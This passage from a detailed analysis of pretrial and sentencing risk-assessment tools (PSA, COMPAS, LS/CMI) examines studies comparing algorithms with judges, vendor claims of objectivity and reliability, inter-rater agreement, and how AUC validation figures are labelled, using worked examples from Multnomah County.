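A simple way around this is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac made this assumption in studying a sentencing tool in Virginia. In their simulation, always following the tool's recommendations would have led to shorter sentences and less imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. But the assumption can fail because judges see things that aren't in the data, as in the two assault cases from Harris County. If a judge detains the more dangerous of two people with the same score, treating them as equally risky understates the detained person's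 risk, which makes the formula look better than it is.

### What the lenient judges reveal

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared a formula with bail judges in New York City. They relied on the city's near-random assignment of judges, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull later did. Strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, but lenient judges release more of them, so the records show outcomes for more of their cases.

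For example, suppose two judges hear the cases of similar groups of 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900 people, 180 of whom miss court. The strict judge releases 800, 150 of whom miss court, so the strict judge's 100 extra detentions prevented about 30 missed court dates. Now suppose the formula detains the 100 people it rates riskiest among the 900 the lenient judge released. If 60 of those 100 missed court, the formula would have prevented 60 missed dates with the same number of extra detentions. We know how those 100 people behaved because the lenient judge released them all.

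The method can show what happens if a formula detains more people than the lenient judge, but not what happens if the formula frees someone whom even that judge would have held. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to simulate outcomes under a range of assumptions about what the judges might have seen. The method also somewhat favors the formula, because the lenient judge has already detained 100 people, perhaps using courtroom information that the formula lacked.

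"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates, from simulations, that a formula could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. A city could not get both reductions in full, because releasing more defendants would give up some of the reduction in crime. The main outcome counted as "crime" was failure to appear in court.

The judges made errors in clear cases as well as borderline ones. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges detained additional people from all along the risk range, rather than just the next-riskiest. According to a summary by the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, judges released about half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, a group with 3.6 times the failure-to-appear rate and 2.4 times the rearrest rate of the whole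 population studied.

Much of judges' error seems to come from how they weigh the current charge. They were most likely to release high-risk people when the charge was minor, and they tended to treat low-risk people as dangerous when it was serious. The PSA's score for new criminal arrest doesn't use the current charge, so a tool like it would at least avoid this mistake.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions instead of predicting defendants' behaviour. This model did better at reducing crime than the judges did. Its only information about risk came from the judges' decisions, so its advantage presumably came from applying their usual policy consistently. This result is one of the few pieces of direct evidence about why formulas outperform judges, a question that Viljoen and colleagues say researchers have not properly tested.

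The model did not use race or ethnicity, and the researchers found that a court using it with a suitable release rule could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. Leaving race out would not guarantee that reduction, because permitted inputs such as age are correlated with race. A court could also choose a release rule that did worse.

These figures come from a model that the researchers trained for the study, not from a product that a court can buy. The model uses *gradient boosted trees*, a machine-learning method that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The PSA and COMPAS are far simpler, so a vendor who cites the 24.7% figure in support of a checklist is using a result from a different formula. The simpler tools might capture much of the same gain, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence on whether machine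 learning beats older methods at predicting crime, but that would need to be tested separately.

### Which judges make mistakes

Averages can hide large differences between judges. In 2024, Ashesh Rambachan reanalyzed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. A judge who detains many people may just be cautious, not bad at predicting risk, so Rambachan looked for decisions that such preferences could not explain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report his estimate that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct.

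The figure is a minimum, so some of the other 80% may also have predicted poorly. Rambachan's conclusion is still more cautious than the one people often draw from Kleinberg and colleagues. He found that replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's was an improvement where the judges made systematic mistakes. Whether replacing every decision was an improvement depended on how the policymaker weighed jailing against misconduct.

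Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) studied 62 bail judges who saw an algorithm's recommendations and could override them. Most would have done better to follow the recommendations, but a minority made more accurate decisions than the algorithm. To see what these judges were doing differently, the economists collected details from the case reports that the algorithm had not used, such as homelessness, out-of-state addresses and aggravating circumstances.

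The better judges were significantly less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a seeming sign of flight risk that was not particularly predictive of misconduct. The extra information in a courtroom can therefore help judges who know what to look for and mislead the rest. This explanation is suggestive at most, because there were 62 judges and only a minority were in the better group. Still, it counts against the idea that a formula must beat every judge, and a court that could identify its better forecasters might want them to override the tool more often than their colleagues do.

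### The PSA on its own

The PSA, a tool that courts use, did worse than unaided bail judges in one comparison. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used interim data from a randomized trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial's main purpose was to measure how the scores affect judges, but its 1,891 cases also allowed the researchers to examine what would have happened if the PSA's recommendations had been final.

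In each case the choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without depositing money. The PSA's recommendation was based on its scores and the county's decision framework. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, it was for cash bail 36% of the time, and the judge required cash bail 25% of the time. The recommendation and the judge's decision differed in 284 of these cases.

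Selective labels are a problem here too, but the records still allow a rough comparison. In 195 of the 284 disagreements, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge required none, so the outcome without cash bail is known. In the other 89, the judge required cash, and nobody can know what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Even if the PSA was right in all 89, it made more mistakes than the judge overall unless at least 53 of the other 195 defendants, or about 27%, misbehaved.

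For violent crime this is almost certain, since only about 5% of defendants in the whole sample had a new violent incident. The margin is much smaller for missed court dates (18% of defendants) and for any new criminal activity (25%), particularly because the people for whom the PSA recommends cash bail should be riskier than average. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined version of this reasoning, which gives a range of possible differences instead of a single estimate. They found that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives, meaning cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. This was especially true for non-white defendants. The PSA's overall error rate was clearly higher only for violent crime.

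Whether this makes the judge better depends on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a wrongful release. For violence, the judge comes out ahead if the needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad. For missed court dates, it has to be at least 1.63 times as bad. Below those ratios the result is ambiguous, and the PSA alone did not come out ahead at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The researchers found that a judge should simply follow the recommendation only where the scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present, and the gain from doing so was tiny.

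The researchers ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an open language model since surpassed by newer systems, and it too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. They present all of these results as an illustration of their method, because the interim data cover about 40% of the trial's cases and come from one county.

The result conflicts less directly with Kleinberg and colleagues' finding than it may seem to, because they compared the formula with judges at equal rates of jailing, which tests how well each ranks defendants. In Dane County, the PSA's recommendations were much harsher than the judge's decisions, and when most people stay out of trouble, a harsher rule will usually produce more false positives even if it ranks people well. The county's decision framework set that level of harshness, and a more lenient one could have turned the same scores into fewer recommendations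 of cash bail. The study is therefore better evidence against the county's combination of scores and framework than against the PSA's ability to tell higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

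## What "objective" and "reliable" mean in the marketing

Proponents of these tools call the scores objective and reliable but rarely define either word. In its 2017 sales brochure, *Northpointe Suite*, equivant calls its jail classification system "validated, court tested and reliable" and says it follows the accepted principles of "objective classification methods". Arnold Ventures has also used the word "objective" for pretrial tools in general.

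"Objective" can mean that a tool applies the same rule to everyone, that it ignores race, that nobody's values affect the result, or that outsiders can check how it works. Marketing tends not to distinguish these meanings, so evidence for one seems to support the others. But a tool that ignores race may still be secret, and designers' values may still affect the results of a tool that is fully public.

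### The same rule for everyone

The tools' best claim to objectivity is that they are consistent. Two defendants with the same entries on the PSA's nine factors get the same scores, whichever clerk is on duty. The same is true of COMPAS and the LS/CMI once someone has entered the answers. Even critics concede that this is an advantage over human judgment, and magistrates in Harris County often disagreed with one another about similar cases. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of technology companies, academic laboratories and civil society groups, is very critical of the tools in most of its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, but it grants that formulas provide "some degree of consistency and replicability".

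COMPAS is less uniform than this suggests, because by default it compares men with men and women with women. A man and a woman with the same raw score can therefore land in different deciles. Each agency can also change the cutoffs for risk levels. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a set of answers for agencies considering the product, suggests that a rural community might treat a violence decile of 7 as high, while a city keeps the cutoff at 8 or raises it to 9. Someone in decile 7 would then be high risk in the rural community and medium risk in the city, with the same record and answers.

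Staff can also override the calculated risk level. Northpointe's examples of reasons for raising it include information that makes the offender seem "more culpable", although culpability is a reason for punishment rather than a sign of what someone will do next. *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending*, a review in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, gives override rates of 33% to 74% for people convicted of sexual offences and 15% to 41% for others, and concludes that overrides tend to make predictions less accurate. The risk level that reaches the court may therefore not be consistent, even though the tool applies the same calculation to everyone.

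### Race, and what COMPAS counts

None of the three tools uses race as an input. It is not among the PSA's nine factors or the eight areas that the LS/CMI scores, and equivant says that race "is not a data element" in COMPAS. Other inputs can still stand in for race, however.

In its post on bias, equivant also tries to address that worry. The company accepts that people of color enter the justice system at disproportionate rates and that a criminal record therefore doesn't "tell the whole story". It says that less than 25% of the data points in the COMPAS assessment are *static* factors, such as a criminal record, which treatment cannot change. The rest include social, psychological and attitudinal information that the person provides. The post is undated, but an index page on equivant's website dates it to October 25, 2018.

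In its reply to Dressel and Farid in January of the same year, however, equivant had stressed that only six of the 137 inputs go into the risk score.

Both statements can be true because they refer to different things. The 25% is the share of static factors in the whole assessment, and the company itself says that most of the assessment isn't used in the risk score. A defendant who fears that an unfair arrest record will produce a high score needs to know the share of static factors in the risk score itself, which the post doesn't give.

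The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* states that the risk scores are "generally taken from static information", which is nearly the opposite of the impression the post creates. The number of inputs can also be misleading, because an input such as "history of violence" is itself a scale made up of several questions. The guide counts 28 items in the violence score and 25 in the general recidivism score.

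In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) used the company's documentation to work out which scales go into each score. Adding the two ages to their counts gives these totals.

| Input | General score | Violence score |
|---|---|---|
| Current age | 1 | 1 |
| Age at first arrest | 1 | 1 |
| Criminal involvement | 4 | – |
| History of violence | – | 9 |
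| History of noncompliance | – | 5 |
| Vocational and educational problems | 12 | 12 |
| Substance abuse | 10 | – |
| **Total items** | **28** | **28** |

In the violence score, 16 of the 28 items (57%) concern age or past record. In the general score, only 6 of 28 (21%) do, which would fit equivant's figure. However, the 2012 guide lists the general score's main factors as criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency, so the formula or its documentation may have changed. The table also gives each score five inputs, while equivant's reply refers to six without naming them.

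Counting items doesn't show how much each one affects the score, and a single item such as age can matter more than a dozen questions about work. Rudin and colleagues tried to estimate the weights from records in Broward County, Florida, and found that both scores depended heavily on age but only weakly on criminal history. That partly supports equivant's claim that COMPAS is not just a summary of a person's criminal record.

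But Rudin, Wang and Coker's data were incomplete. They had counted charges, and the company's researchers replied that COMPAS uses arrests. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) reports that when they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between criminal history and COMPAS scores. If criminal history does matter little to the score, the answers about jobs, schooling and drugs may matter more. One COMPAS question asks how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, and a defendant could reasonably object to that more than to a question about past convictions.

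### Choices that data cannot settle

The claim that the tools are free of human values is the weakest of the four. The Partnership on AI calls it "a serious misunderstanding" to consider them objective or neutral simply because they use data. Someone has to decide what to predict, which facts to use and what score counts as high risk.

Two pretrial tools can define failure differently. Northpointe built its pretrial scale from data on felony defendants assessed in Kent County, Michigan, between January 2005 and December 2008, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019). It counted a missed court date or a new *felony* arrest as failure. The PSA's score for new criminal arrest isn't limited to felonies, so a released defendant arrested for minor shoplifting could count as a failure in the PSA's data but not in Northpointe's. Statistics can show how well each tool predicts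 its own outcome, but not whether shoplifting is a good enough reason to worry about releasing someone.

Designers also have to decide which facts are fair to use. Age predicts new arrests well, but the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* notes that a pretrial tool in New York could not use age, sex or marital status. The rule presumably makes the tool's predictions a little less accurate, and the state may have good reasons to accept that.

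The violence score involves a similar trade-off. According to the guide, someone who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of breaking supervision, can score medium or high without any arrest for violence. Northpointe explains that it could have built a scale on which only people with violent records scored high, but that such a scale would predict poorly. Preferring the more accurate scale is defensible, but it is also a moral choice, because a court might think it wrong to label someone with no record of violence a violent risk.

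The labels also depend on judgment. In the guide, a decile of 5 for substance abuse means a problem is "highly probable", while a decile of 5 for financial problems means one is "unlikely". There may be good clinical reasons for this difference, but the ranking alone doesn't justify it. Northpointe acknowledges this elsewhere, telling agencies that they can set the cutoffs to reflect "local policy and tolerance of risk". With the PSA, most of this judgment goes into the decision framework, which is why the same violence flag has such different consequences in New Orleans and Arizona.

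Interviews require a different sort of judgment, because an LS/CMI assessor has to decide whether a person's attitudes favour crime and whether their friends are a bad influence. Two conscientious assessors could hear the same answer and disagree. COMPAS reduces this problem by using fixed questions that the person can answer alone, but it then depends on the person's honesty. Northpointe includes tests for defensive, careless or inconsistent answers, but it also made a judgment when it set them to flag the most suspicious 5% to 10% of people.

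None of this makes the tools arbitrary. Judges make the same choices, usually without stating them. A county that adopts a tool can at least debate those choices once for everybody, but only if people can see what they are.

### Open to inspection

Anyone with a defendant's record and the official fact sheet can recalculate the PSA scores by hand. Agencies that buy the LS/CMI forms can also see the items and add them up, but a defendant can't look them up for free.

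COMPAS is the least open of the three, because its weights are a trade secret. Even with the weights, a reader would probably get the wrong violence score from the published formula, which is incomplete. The formula multiplies age by a single weight, so each extra year should lower the score by the same amount. But in Broward County, Rudin and colleagues estimated that each extra year lowered the raw violence score by about 0.2 points up to age 22 and by less than 0.03 after 48. The company's researchers replied that the formula was a "clearly informal description" for practitioners and that the details of how the model treats age were beyond the scope of the guide containing it.

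The company also pointed out that agencies already have full access to the variables and the scoring process. Rudin and colleagues observed that the person being scored does not have this access.

### What reliability measures

Reliability is consistency of measurement. The Bureau of Justice Assistance distinguishes *internal consistency*, which is how well the items in a scale correlate with one another, from *inter-rater reliability*, which is how closely different assessors agree about the same person. A third type, *test-retest reliability*, is how closely a person's results match on two occasions. For a court, agreement between assessors matters most, because a defendant's score shouldn't depend on who filled in the form.

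The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* concludes that COMPAS is reliable on the basis of the other two. It reports an average internal consistency of 0.70, out of a maximum of 1, among 1,077 California prisoners. It gives no such figure for the general and violence risk scores, on the grounds that each is a linear equation. This is a fair technical reason, since the inputs to such an equation, such as age and job problems, don't have to resemble each other. But the internal consistency figures therefore describe the needs scales, not the two risk scores that a court is most likely to see.

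The test-retest evidence is better. In a California study by outside researchers, COMPAS scales had an average correlation of 0.88 between two testings, compared with 0.64 for the LSI-R, the predecessor of the LS/CMI. People evidently give COMPAS much the same answers both times, but those answers could still be false.

When agencies asked how closely different interviewers agreed, Northpointe gave no figure. It said it had designed COMPAS to avoid the problem by relying on official records and fixed questions, without requiring a loosely structured interview. This is plausible, but in the same document Northpointe lets agencies gather the answers through a "guided discussion", which brings back some of the interviewer's influence.

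Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft study of a New Mexico jail, uses "reliability" more loosely still, assessing it by how long staff took to classify prisoners and how often they overrode the result (about 4.8% of the time). A low override rate shows that staff usually accept the classification, but not that two officers would have reached the same one.

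The usual measure of agreement between assessors is the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC. In its simplest form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from disagreement between assessors:

ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance between assessors)

Suppose scores have a variance of 40 between people and 10 between assessors scoring the same person. The ICC is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. Researchers often call anything above 0.60 good and anything above 0.75 excellent, according to *Psychometric properties of the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment*, a review of a tool for domestic violence. Yet if the assessors' errors follow a bell curve, two assessors would still differ by more than 3 points on the same person about half the time, which can change the risk level of someone near a cutoff.

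The ICC also depends on how much the people in the sample differ from one another. If the same assessors scored a group of very similar people, with a between-person variance of only 10, the ICC would fall to 0.5 even though the assessors were just as careful. A high ICC from a mixed population may therefore not apply to a more uniform one.

Most importantly, assessors can agree with each other and still be wrong. If every assessor wrongly added 5 points for visible tattoos, they would all agree. The formula would count their shared mistake as a real difference between the people being assessed, so the ICC might even rise.

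### Agreement in research and in practice

A study of the LS/CMI shows that assessors can agree with one another without scoring accurately. In *An Examination of the Inter-Rater Reliability and Rater Accuracy*, Labrecque and colleagues (2018) asked four trained university students to score nine recorded interviews, then compared their scores with those of expert trainers. The students agreed with one another adequately or strongly in most areas, but their agreement with the experts varied widely. They did better on education, work and family, and worse on companions and attitudes to crime, where an assessor has to interpret the answers.

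The study is small, with four student raters and nine interviews. It also doesn't measure disagreement caused by differences in interviewing, because all the raters heard the same recordings. In practice, one interviewer might put a person at ease and learn about a drug problem that another would miss.

*Is it possible to use the HCR-20 V2 to assess the risk*, a study of French offenders, reports an ICC of 0.88 for the LS/CMI's total score. That is high, but it may apply to the average of the raters' scores, which is more reliable than one assessor's score. If there were two raters, the ICC for a single assessor would be about 0.79.

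Raters often agree less when a tool is used in real cases than in research. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which experts rate personality traits as well as conduct, had ICCs of 0.86 to 0.94 in controlled research, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*. *Reliability of risk assessment measures used in sexually violent predator proceedings* reports an ICC of only 0.60 for the PCL-R in real proceedings to confine people as sexually violent predators, compared with 0.74 for the Minnesota Sex Offender Screening Tool-Revised and 0.78 for the Static-99. All three figures were below those in the tools' manuals.

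The decline is not inevitable. In *Field reliability of the SAVRY with juvenile probation officers* (2012), a study of a violence assessment for young people, a probation officer and a trained research assistant each rated 80 real cases, and their agreement on the total score was excellent. Good training and good information may have helped. By contrast, in one study in the domestic violence review, the second rater had only the first rater's notes, and the ICC was just 0.29.

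For most tools in American corrections, there has been little evidence on whether different raters give the same scores. Desmarais and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of how well 19 tools predicted reoffending in the United States, and only two reported how closely raters agreed. The CSG Justice Center, a policy organisation that works with state governments, advises agencies to have experienced staff check new assessors' ratings before those assessors score real cases, which will give an agency more information about its own scores than it can get from a brochure.

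The PSA should show more agreement than interview tools, because its factors come from records and courts must automate the scoring. But none of these studies measured agreement for the PSA.

### Scores that lean toward the client

Scattered disagreement between assessors is noise, but assessors can also lean in a predictable direction. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). The researchers offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a free two-day workshop on assessing sexually violent predators in return for agreeing to do some paid consulting.

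Researchers told some evaluators that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. In fact, all 108 who completed the work reviewed the same four case files and scored each offender on the same two risk tools. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores than those who believed the defence had. The gap was much larger on the more subjective of the two tools, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

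Because the files were the same, the most likely explanation for the gap is which side the experts believed they were working for. The experiment also supports one of the proponents' arguments, since this belief had less effect on scores from the tool that left less to judgment. However, In-Mind reports that researchers have found a smaller but measurable bias even on tools that use only factual items, such as the number of past offences, where everyone should get the same answer.

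The effect may not be as large in a bail court, because the experts thought they were working for one side in an adversarial case, whereas a pretrial clerk or probation officer has no client. But people can be biased for other reasons. In-Mind describes a survey of 151 forensic experts in the Netherlands, who gave particular weight to an offender's lack of empathy for the victim. Research has not linked that trait to sexual reoffending, but it makes an offender seem worse. An LS/CMI interviewer who dislikes someone's attitude could make a similar mistake when scoring it.

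### Errors in the record

A tool that applies the same rule to every defendant can still be given wrong facts. Rudin and colleagues argue that long questionnaires make this likely, because with more than 100 questions, even a 1% error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every form.

If each entry on a 137-entry form has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the form has a 75% chance of at least one mistake and about a 40% chance of two or more. Most of those entries don't affect the risk score, though. The chance of at least one mistake is about 25% for the 28 items in the violence score and about 9% for the PSA's nine factors. The 1% rate is only an illustration, and not every mistake would change someone's risk level, but the comparison supports the broader point that shorter tools have fewer chances for mistakes.

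Rudin and colleagues also found people in Broward County whose scores looked too low. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including battery on a police officer and attempted robbery with a deadly weapon, yet was in decile 1 for violence, the lowest possible. This could be a data error or the correct result, since an older person can score low despite a violent history. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not have the full formula or all the questionnaire answers. A defendant with a surprisingly high score would have the same difficulty telling whether it was a mistake.

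People can still make mistakes with simple, public tools. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone entered a much shorter criminal history than the defendant had. The court released the defendant, who killed a bystander before the trial. With an open formula, a lawyer or clerk who checks in time can at least find such an error by redoing the sum.

Automation can prevent some of these errors. In *Effects of Automating Recidivism Risk Assessment on Reliability*, Duwe and Rocque (2017) found that automated scoring in Minnesota reduced disagreement between raters and improved prediction, though they called the results "somewhat preliminary". But automated scoring also copies mistakes in the records it uses. If a court database lists a dismissed charge as a conviction, clerks and software that rely on it will all produce the same wrong score.

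## What "validated" means

A score can be consistent and still predict a defendant's behavior poorly. Vendors respond to this concern by calling their tools "validated". *Are Validated Assessments Worth the Hype?*, an undated post on the vendor equivant's website, explains the term by comparing two ways to judge the temperature outside, looking out of the window and reading a thermometer. A guess from the window may be roughly right on a sunny July day, but a window is not an instrument for measuring temperature. The company argues that a validated tool is like the thermometer because it measures what its makers intend it to.

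A risk score, like a weather forecast, estimates the chance of something that may never happen. That makes it harder to check than a thermometer reading, which measures something that already exists and can be compared with a second thermometer. One dry day can't show whether a 30% chance of rain was a good forecast, but it should rain on about 30 of every 100 days with that forecast. Researchers test risk tools in a similar way, by following many people and comparing their scores with what they did.

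### Kinds of validity

The post lists several kinds of validity. *Content validity* is how relevant and useful each question is to what the scale measures. *Construct validity* is how well the questions stay on that subject, so a scale for depression shouldn't mostly pick up anxiety. *Predictive validity* is how well the scores predict a later outcome, and *external validity* is how far the results hold for other people, places and times. *Internal validity* is how confidently one can say that one thing causes another. It matters less for a risk score, because a tool can predict missed court dates without identifying their cause.

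equivant gives a good example of a question that fails. A reading test asks children which of four things does not belong in a backyard, and the expected answer is a couch. A child from a town where people keep old couches outside could read perfectly well and get it wrong. The COMPAS question about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage may have a similar flaw, since the answer depends on the local economy as well as on the person.

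The kind of validity that matters most depends on how a court or agency uses the result. Probation officers use the COMPAS needs scales to choose treatment, so those scales should measure drug or family problems accurately, whether or not they predict anything. For a bail score, predictive validity matters most. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* discusses predictive, construct and content validity under separate headings, but the word "validated" alone does not indicate which kind is meant.

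A validation study of a pretrial tool usually tests how well the tool predicts. The Connecticut Sentencing Commission's *Connecticut Pretrial Tool Assessment Report* (2019) describes such tests as the most common type of research on these tools. For example, DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues tested how well the PSA predicts and whether this differs by race and gender. No single study can establish external validity, which requires repeating the test elsewhere.

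National guidelines from the CSG Justice Center state that predictive validity is a property of the assessment results, not of the instrument. Strictly speaking, then, calling a tool "validated" can only mean that its results have predicted a certain outcome for certain people over a certain period. For most of the tools reviewed in *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings* (Desmarais and Singh, 2013), only one or two American studies had examined validity.

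### "At least 65% of the time"

Another undated post, equivant's *3 Things We Should Be Talking About*, addresses how good a validated tool should be. It says researchers in psychology and criminology recommend that a tool make accurate predictions "at least 65% of the time". In its example, a tool predicts that John Doe will reoffend within three months of release. An agency can check whether he did, then see whether the tool "got things right" in at least 65% of cases.

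The post doesn't cite a source for this standard, but it looks like a misreading of an AUC of 0.65. An AUC describes pairs of people, and the researcher already knows that exactly one person in each pair had a new arrest. A judge has a single defendant and doesn't know the outcome.

In the earlier example, 20 of 100 released defendants have a new arrest. The tool classes 36 people as high risk, and 12 of them have a new arrest. Comparing each defendant who has a new arrest with each who doesn't gives an AUC of 0.65.

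There is a shortcut for tools with only two levels. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the event whom the tool classed as high risk, here 12 of 20, or 60%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the event whom it did not, here 56 of 80, or 70%. The AUC is the average of the two. The share of correct predictions is also an average of the two, but one that depends on the base rate:

share correct = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

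If the sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so does the AUC, but the other results change with the base rate.

| Base rate | AUC | Correct predictions | High-risk labels that prove right | Correct if the tool labels nobody high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.65 | 69.5% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 20% | 0.65 | 68% | 33% | 80% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 65% | 67% | 50% |

For this tool, the AUC equals the share of correct predictions only when half the people have the event. The last column shows a bigger problem with equivant's standard. About 17% of the people in Multnomah County's study had a new arrest, so a tool that predicted no new arrests for anyone would be right about 83% of the time and would easily meet that standard.

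In its 2018 reply to Dressel and Farid, equivant referred to an "increasingly accepted AUC standard of 0.70". A tool with an AUC of 0.66 would fail that standard, and a reader who took the 65% figure to mean an AUC of 0.65 would think the tool it describes had failed too.

The John Doe example is also misleading, because COMPAS reports a rank within a comparison group, not a prediction that a particular man will reoffend by a particular date. Desmarais and Singh warn that even if 60% of people with a certain score reoffended, this does not mean an individual with that score has a 60% chance of reoffending. That is a little too strict, since 60% is a reasonable estimate for a judge who knows only the score, though judges usually know more. The post is right to suggest asking how researchers tested a tool, whether they were independent, and whether they tested it on local people.

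### The PSA in Multnomah County

The January 2026 study by Lovins and Magnuson is an example of a current validation. Staff in Multnomah County completed 34,920 PSA assessments between June 2023 and December 2025. The researchers kept 7,077, using only closed cases and each person's first assessment. They then checked whether outcomes became more common as scores rose, and calculated AUCs.

The rate of new arrests rose with each group, from 7.5% in group 1 to 15.7%, 19.1%, 25.9%, 30.1% and 32.4% in group 6. The rate of missed court dates rose from 14.5% in group 1 to 43.6% in group 5, then dipped to 43.2% in group 6. The scores are clearly predictive, although about two thirds of the people in the highest group had no new arrest.

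| People | AUC, missed court | AUC, new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.633 | 0.658 |
| Men | 0.639 | 0.666 |
| Women | 0.619 | 0.626 |
| White | 0.630 | 0.646 |
| Black | 0.607 | 0.627 |
| Hispanic | 0.635 | 0.677 |
| Misdemeanour cases | 0.631 | 0.634 |
| Felony cases | 0.587 | 0.592 |

Small gaps in this table may be due to chance. For example, the sample included only about 1,400 women, so their AUC for new arrests could easily be off by 0.04 in either direction. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between women and men.

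The results for felonies are more worrying, because a wrong decision can do the most harm in those cases. The overall AUC for new arrests is higher than the AUC for either misdemeanours or felonies alone. This can happen because the overall AUC also includes pairs of one felony and one misdemeanour defendant, which the tool apparently ranks better. A judge comparing felony defendants therefore gets less help from the tool than the overall AUC suggests. Lovins and Magnuson couldn't establish the reason for the felony results, but they point out that felony cases take longer, which leaves more time for a missed hearing or an arrest whatever the defendant's score.

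If so, using only closed cases may make the PSA look better than it is, since the longest cases were the most likely to be still open and so left out. But the researchers do not list release from jail among their selection criteria. Anyone who stayed in jail throughout the case would count as a success, and if such people mostly had high scores, the PSA would look worse than it is.

Lovins and Magnuson write that validation should show that a tool is reliable, meaning that different assessors using it give consistent scores, but neither of the analyses in their study compares assessors. When they say that the PSA "reliably predicts" new arrests, they are describing its AUC.

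### The violence flag, step by step

Of the 485 people with the PSA's violence flag, 10.1% had a new arrest for a violent offence, compared with 5.8% of the 6,592 people without it. In whole people, that gives:

| | New violent arrest | No new violent arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49 | 436 | 485 |
| Not flagged | 382 | 6,210 | 6,592 |
| Total | 431 | 6,646 | 7,077 |

The flag's sensitivity is 49 ÷ 431, or about 11%, so it missed almost nine in ten of the people who had a new violent arrest. Its specificity is 6,210 ÷ 6,646, or about 93%. The average of the two is 0.524, the AUC that Lovins and Magnuson report. The AUC is close to 0.5 because most pairs of one person from each outcome column are ties. In about 83% of these pairs, neither person has the flag.

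The flag was correct for 49 + 6,210 = 6,259 people, or 88%, far above equivant's 65%. But flagging nobody would have been correct for 6,646 people, or 94%. The flag lowers accuracy because it wrongly flagged 436 people and correctly flagged only 49.

A flag with an AUC this low can still be useful. If this one had picked out only those 49 people, all of whom had a new violent arrest, any judge would want to see it. Its AUC would still be just 0.557, because it would have missed the other 382 people who had such an arrest. People with the real flag were 1.7 times as likely as others to have a new violent arrest, but nine in ten of them did not have one. Its AUC was also close to chance in every subgroup (0.503 to 0.546). Lovins and Magnuson recommend that the county keep the flag out of its reports to judges, which seems right.

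### Acceptable, good or poor

Validation studies often label an AUC with a word such as "poor" or "good", and the label depends on which scale the researchers use. The Connecticut Sentencing Commission cites a scale on which an AUC from 0.60 to 0.69 is poor and a tool must reach 0.80 to be good. The R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* gives a scale on which 0.64 to 0.70 is good. Lovins and Magnuson have a third scale with different labels.

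| Multnomah result | AUC | Connecticut Sentencing Commission | R Street Institute | Lovins and Magnuson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 0.658 | Poor | Good | Moderate |
| Missed court | 0.633 | Poor | Fair | Acceptable |
| New arrest, felony cases | 0.592 | Failure | Fair | Weak |
| Violence flag | 0.524 | Failure | Poor | No evidence |

Even within one study, the same value can get different labels. In Lovins and Magnuson's table, 0.658 falls in the "moderate" band, but they describe it as "acceptable" in their results.

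The more lenient boundaries, at roughly 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71, match a rule of thumb in psychology for small, medium and large differences between two groups. A "medium" difference means the groups' average scores are half a standard deviation apart. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the two curves overlap by about 80%. That may be respectable given how hard human behaviour is to predict, but "good" suggests something better to a judge or county official who doesn't know the scale.

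The same problem affects reviews. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) examined 11 studies of six pretrial tools and found "good to excellent" predictive validity in most cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the range of AUCs in that review as 0.64 to 0.73, which is good to excellent on the lenient scale but poor to fair on the Connecticut scale. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) did not sort AUCs into such bands, because the published boundaries are inconsistent and the right ones depend on how a court uses the tool. It still described the tools' overall performance as "poor to moderate".

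### When a modest AUC is enough

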